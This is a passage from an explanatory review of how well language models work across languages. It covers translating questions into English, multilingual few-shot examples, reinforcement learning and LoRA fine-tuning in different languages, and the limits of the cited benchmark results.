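The bilingual models gained 2.2 points in Kazakh and 4.3 in Mongolian, while the English-first models lost about a point. Beibitkhan suggests they differ because English-first models already work through English internally. The break-even rule is a simpler explanation. The English-first models did so well in Kazakh that they would have to keep about 96% of their performance (88.2 / 92.2) through both translations to break even, while the bilingual models needed to keep only 83% in Mongolian. However, gains of this size could be due to chance, since there were only 50 questions and two bilingual models.

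The eighth model, Aya Expanse, scored 15.7 when it answered directly in Kazakh and 20.0 after the round trip through English. It often wrote Kyrgyz, a related language, instead of Kazakh. Answering in English can't help much if the model then has to translate the answer into a language it can't write.

Round trips can also happen without the user's knowledge, because software that links several AI agents often has them communicate in English. In *Translating the Translator*, Agrawal (2026) compared agents communicating in English with agents communicating in the user's language, using the small model Aya-23-8B. Switching to English lowered accuracy by 13.0 points in Spanish and 30.6 in Hindi, with Chinese and Arabic in between. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, so some of the loss may come from correct answers whose wording changed when translated back.

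### Does translation help with fact-checking?

*Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (Shah, 2026) contains one of the largest reported gains, but also one of the hardest to interpret. The study gave two small models 190 claims per language, with evidence from fact-checking articles. The models labelled each claim as supported, refuted, lacking enough evidence or having conflicting evidence. GPT-4o-mini translated the Greek and Romanian claims into English for comparison.

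| Model | Romanian (%) | Romanian put into English (%) | Greek (%) | Greek put into English (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.89 | 50.53 | 24.74 | 64.21 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 34.21 | 42.63 | 46.84 | 51.05 |

But 171 of the 190 Romanian claims are labelled "Refuted" and none "Supported", so a program that always answered "Refuted" would have scored at least 90%. Shah acknowledges that the scores mostly reflect how often a model gives that answer. Llama may have understood the translated claims better, or it may simply be more likely to call a claim false in English than in Romanian. Testing on equal numbers of true and false claims would distinguish these explanations.

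### Translating only the questions a model misreads

Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, kept the original question and inserted an English translation at the start of the model's reasoning. They wanted to know whether models go wrong when reading the question, reasoning about it or writing the answer.

On easy mathematics in ten languages, not including Chinese, giving Qwen3-4B the English version of each question raised its average accuracy from 81.1% to 91.9%. Its accuracy in Swahili rose from 29.3% to 88.0%. Taking the answer from the reasoning trace instead of the final reply left the average unchanged, so the model made few errors in writing the answer. Most of the gap on this test therefore seems to come from difficulty reading the questions.

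The experiment probably overstates the reading problem, because the inserted text was the test's own English version, which would also correct any mistake in the Swahili or Telugu version of a question. When GPT-4.1 translated the questions instead, the average was 89.4%, and Telugu reached 80.5%, compared with 87.7% using the test's English version. Translation errors by GPT-4.1 could also explain that difference.

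Kang and colleagues then trained a small network to detect misreadings from the model's internal state at the end of its reasoning. They translated only the questions it flagged. With 19% of questions translated, average accuracy was 88.0%, close to the 89.4% from translating every question. The method worked less well on science questions. It raised average accuracy there from 72.7% to 74.3%, compared with 76.5% for full translation.

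This remedy makes up for weak reading skill, and it barely lowered mathematics accuracy in English, from 96.5% to 96.3%. Keeping the original question in the prompt should also preserve local names and details. The tests covered only mathematics and science, so the benefit for local questions is unconfirmed.

Users asking about an obscure fact may get better answers by pasting in a relevant passage than by translating the question, because Gemini 2.0 Flash had far less trouble using a passage in another language than recalling the fact from memory.

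### Worked examples in several languages

Users can also put a few solved problems in the prompt before the real question. Tu, Xue and Shi (2025), in *Blessing of Multilinguality*, tested whether the language of those examples matters. They gave eight models six examples in English, in a mixture of widely used languages, or in the language of the question. For mathematics, the worked solutions were always in English, so only the language of the example questions changed.

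Examples in a mixture of languages beat English-only examples in 18 of 24 comparisons on less-documented languages. Examples in the question's language beat the mixture in 22 of 24. For Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy in mathematics was 57.1% with English examples, 66.0% with the mixture and 68.5% with examples in the question's language.

Some of the gains on the other two tests probably come from getting the model to give a usable answer. In one of them, the model has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. With English examples, Llama 3.1 scored 29.7% in Persian, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The mixture raised its score to 58.0%.

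Even unrelated sentences in other languages helped a little when Tu and colleagues put one before each English example. Accuracy was higher with French, Japanese or Chinese sentences than with English ones in 44 of 54 comparisons, though only 20 of those gains were statistically significant. An unrelated sentence can't teach the model mathematics or supply a missing fact, so the examples seem to help a model use skill it already has in the language. There is no evidence that they improve access to stored knowledge.

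For widely used languages, giving the model examples in the language of the question can work better than translating the question. On mathematics questions in these languages, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 87.3% with such examples and 78.6% when Google Translate translated the questions into English. In less-documented languages, translation did better, averaging 63.4% compared with 60.3% for the examples. The examples make prompts longer but don't change the model, so a user can leave them out when asking in English.

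### Reinforcement learning in one language

Developers can change the model itself. *GRPO Beyond English* (Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues, 2026) studies group relative policy optimization, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes several answers to the same problem and a program checks each one. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in better-than-average answers and lowers it for those in worse-than-average answers.

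The team trained nine models of up to 8 billion parameters on puzzles in logic, arithmetic and similar subjects. They trained separate copies in each of eleven languages and one copy on all eleven. In the results below, a correct answer earned extra reward if the model reasoned in English. Each figure is the gain in percentage points on new puzzles of the types used in training, averaged over the nine models.

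| Trained in | Tested in English | Tested in Chinese | Tested in Japanese | Tested in Telugu | Tested in Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 25.9 | 20.5 | 21.5 | 18.9 | 17.3 |
| Chinese | 22.4 | 27.5 | 24.6 | 20.3 | 18.3 |
| Japanese | 22.0 | 22.5 | 26.8 | 21.2 | 18.9 |
| Telugu | 20.8 | 20.3 | 22.7 | 31.2 | 20.5 |
| Swahili | 20.4 | 18.3 | 18.6 | 18.7 | 32.2 |
| All eleven | 23.8 | 23.1 | 23.9 | 22.6 | 20.7 |

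Most of the gain from training in one language carries over to others, but the training language still determines whether the gap between languages grows or shrinks. Training in English raises English accuracy by 5.4 points more than Chinese accuracy, which widens an existing English lead. Training in Chinese raises Chinese accuracy by 5.1 points more than English accuracy, but English improves by 3.5 points less than it would with English training. Training on all eleven languages leaves the gap between English and Chinese almost unchanged.

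The advantage of training in Chinese over English nearly disappears on types of puzzle the models had not practised. On these puzzles, training in Chinese raised accuracy in Chinese by 8.9 points, and training in English raised it by 8.5. Much of the advantage on practised puzzles may therefore come from familiarity with their Chinese wording rather than from better Chinese in general.

The team also tried rewarding models for reasoning in the language of the question. On languages used in training, this gave average scores 1.3 to 4.1 points lower than rewarding English reasoning, depending on the model. The loss was smaller in Chinese than in Swahili, Telugu or Bengali. A developer who wants Chinese users to be able to read the reasoning may well accept that loss.

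Training can do more serious harm on hard mathematics. After further training, Qwen3-8B, which Alibaba had already trained to reason, improved by 0.9 points on easy mathematics in the training language, but on hard problems it fell by 14.1 points in that language and 18.1 in others. These are averages over the eleven training languages, and the damage was mostly limited to copies trained without English problems. Mixing in some English helped less than training entirely in English. The base version of the same model gained 17.2 points on hard problems, so the training seems to have damaged abilities that the finished model already had.

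Dobler and colleagues ran each combination only once and left out a common penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point. Other training settings might avoid some of the damage. The study shows that this training can improve reasoning across languages, but it provides little evidence about access to stored facts, because the puzzles need almost no factual knowledge.

### Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples

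Dymkiewicz, Vulić and colleagues (2025), in *Donors and Recipients*, tested a kind of training that needs far fewer resources. They used LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Each run used at most 300 examples from one test in one language. They then measured how scores changed on four tests in eleven languages, for nine models with up to 8 billion parameters.

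Training a model in one language raised its scores on the same test in other languages by an average of 1.25 points, about 62% of the gain in the training language. Training in English helped other languages most, at 1.53 points. Spanish gained the most from training in other languages, at 2.13 points, and Bengali the least, at 0.60. Training in English raised Chinese scores by 1.78 points, and training in Chinese raised English scores by 1.34.

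These averages depend heavily on one test, TruthfulQA, which checks whether models repeat common misconceptions. Scores on it rose by 3.91 points, while scores on the other three tests changed by 0.69, 0.41 and −0.03. The team trained models on the full text of the TruthfulQA answers but only on the answer letters for the other tests, which may partly explain the difference. The donor and recipient rankings are therefore weak evidence about which languages to use for other tasks.

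A few hundred examples are unlikely to teach a model much of a language or many new facts. The gains more likely come from learning how to approach a particular test, a narrow skill. After models were trained on the same test in another language, their English scores rose by 1.30 points on average and fell by a point or more in only 4.7% of cases. With 400 test questions, a one-point fall is four answers, so some of those cases are probably noise.

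### Remedies aimed at stored knowledge

Fewer methods target facts that a model knows in one language but can't recall in another. Word-by-word translation during pretraining, alignment training and teaching a model to work out the original spelling of names have each helped models recall such facts in some tests, but the gains were small, uncertain or limited to certain models. None of these results establishes how much accuracy, if any, a large model would lose in its dominant language.

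Results from models adapted to Greek, Polish, Persian and Arabic suggest that continued pretraining on regional text can improve both skill and knowledge. But it can also lower scores in other languages, as it did for Sailor2 in Chinese and French. The results on hard mathematics are a good reason for developers adapting an English-dominant model to Chinese to keep some English in the training data and test English again afterwards.
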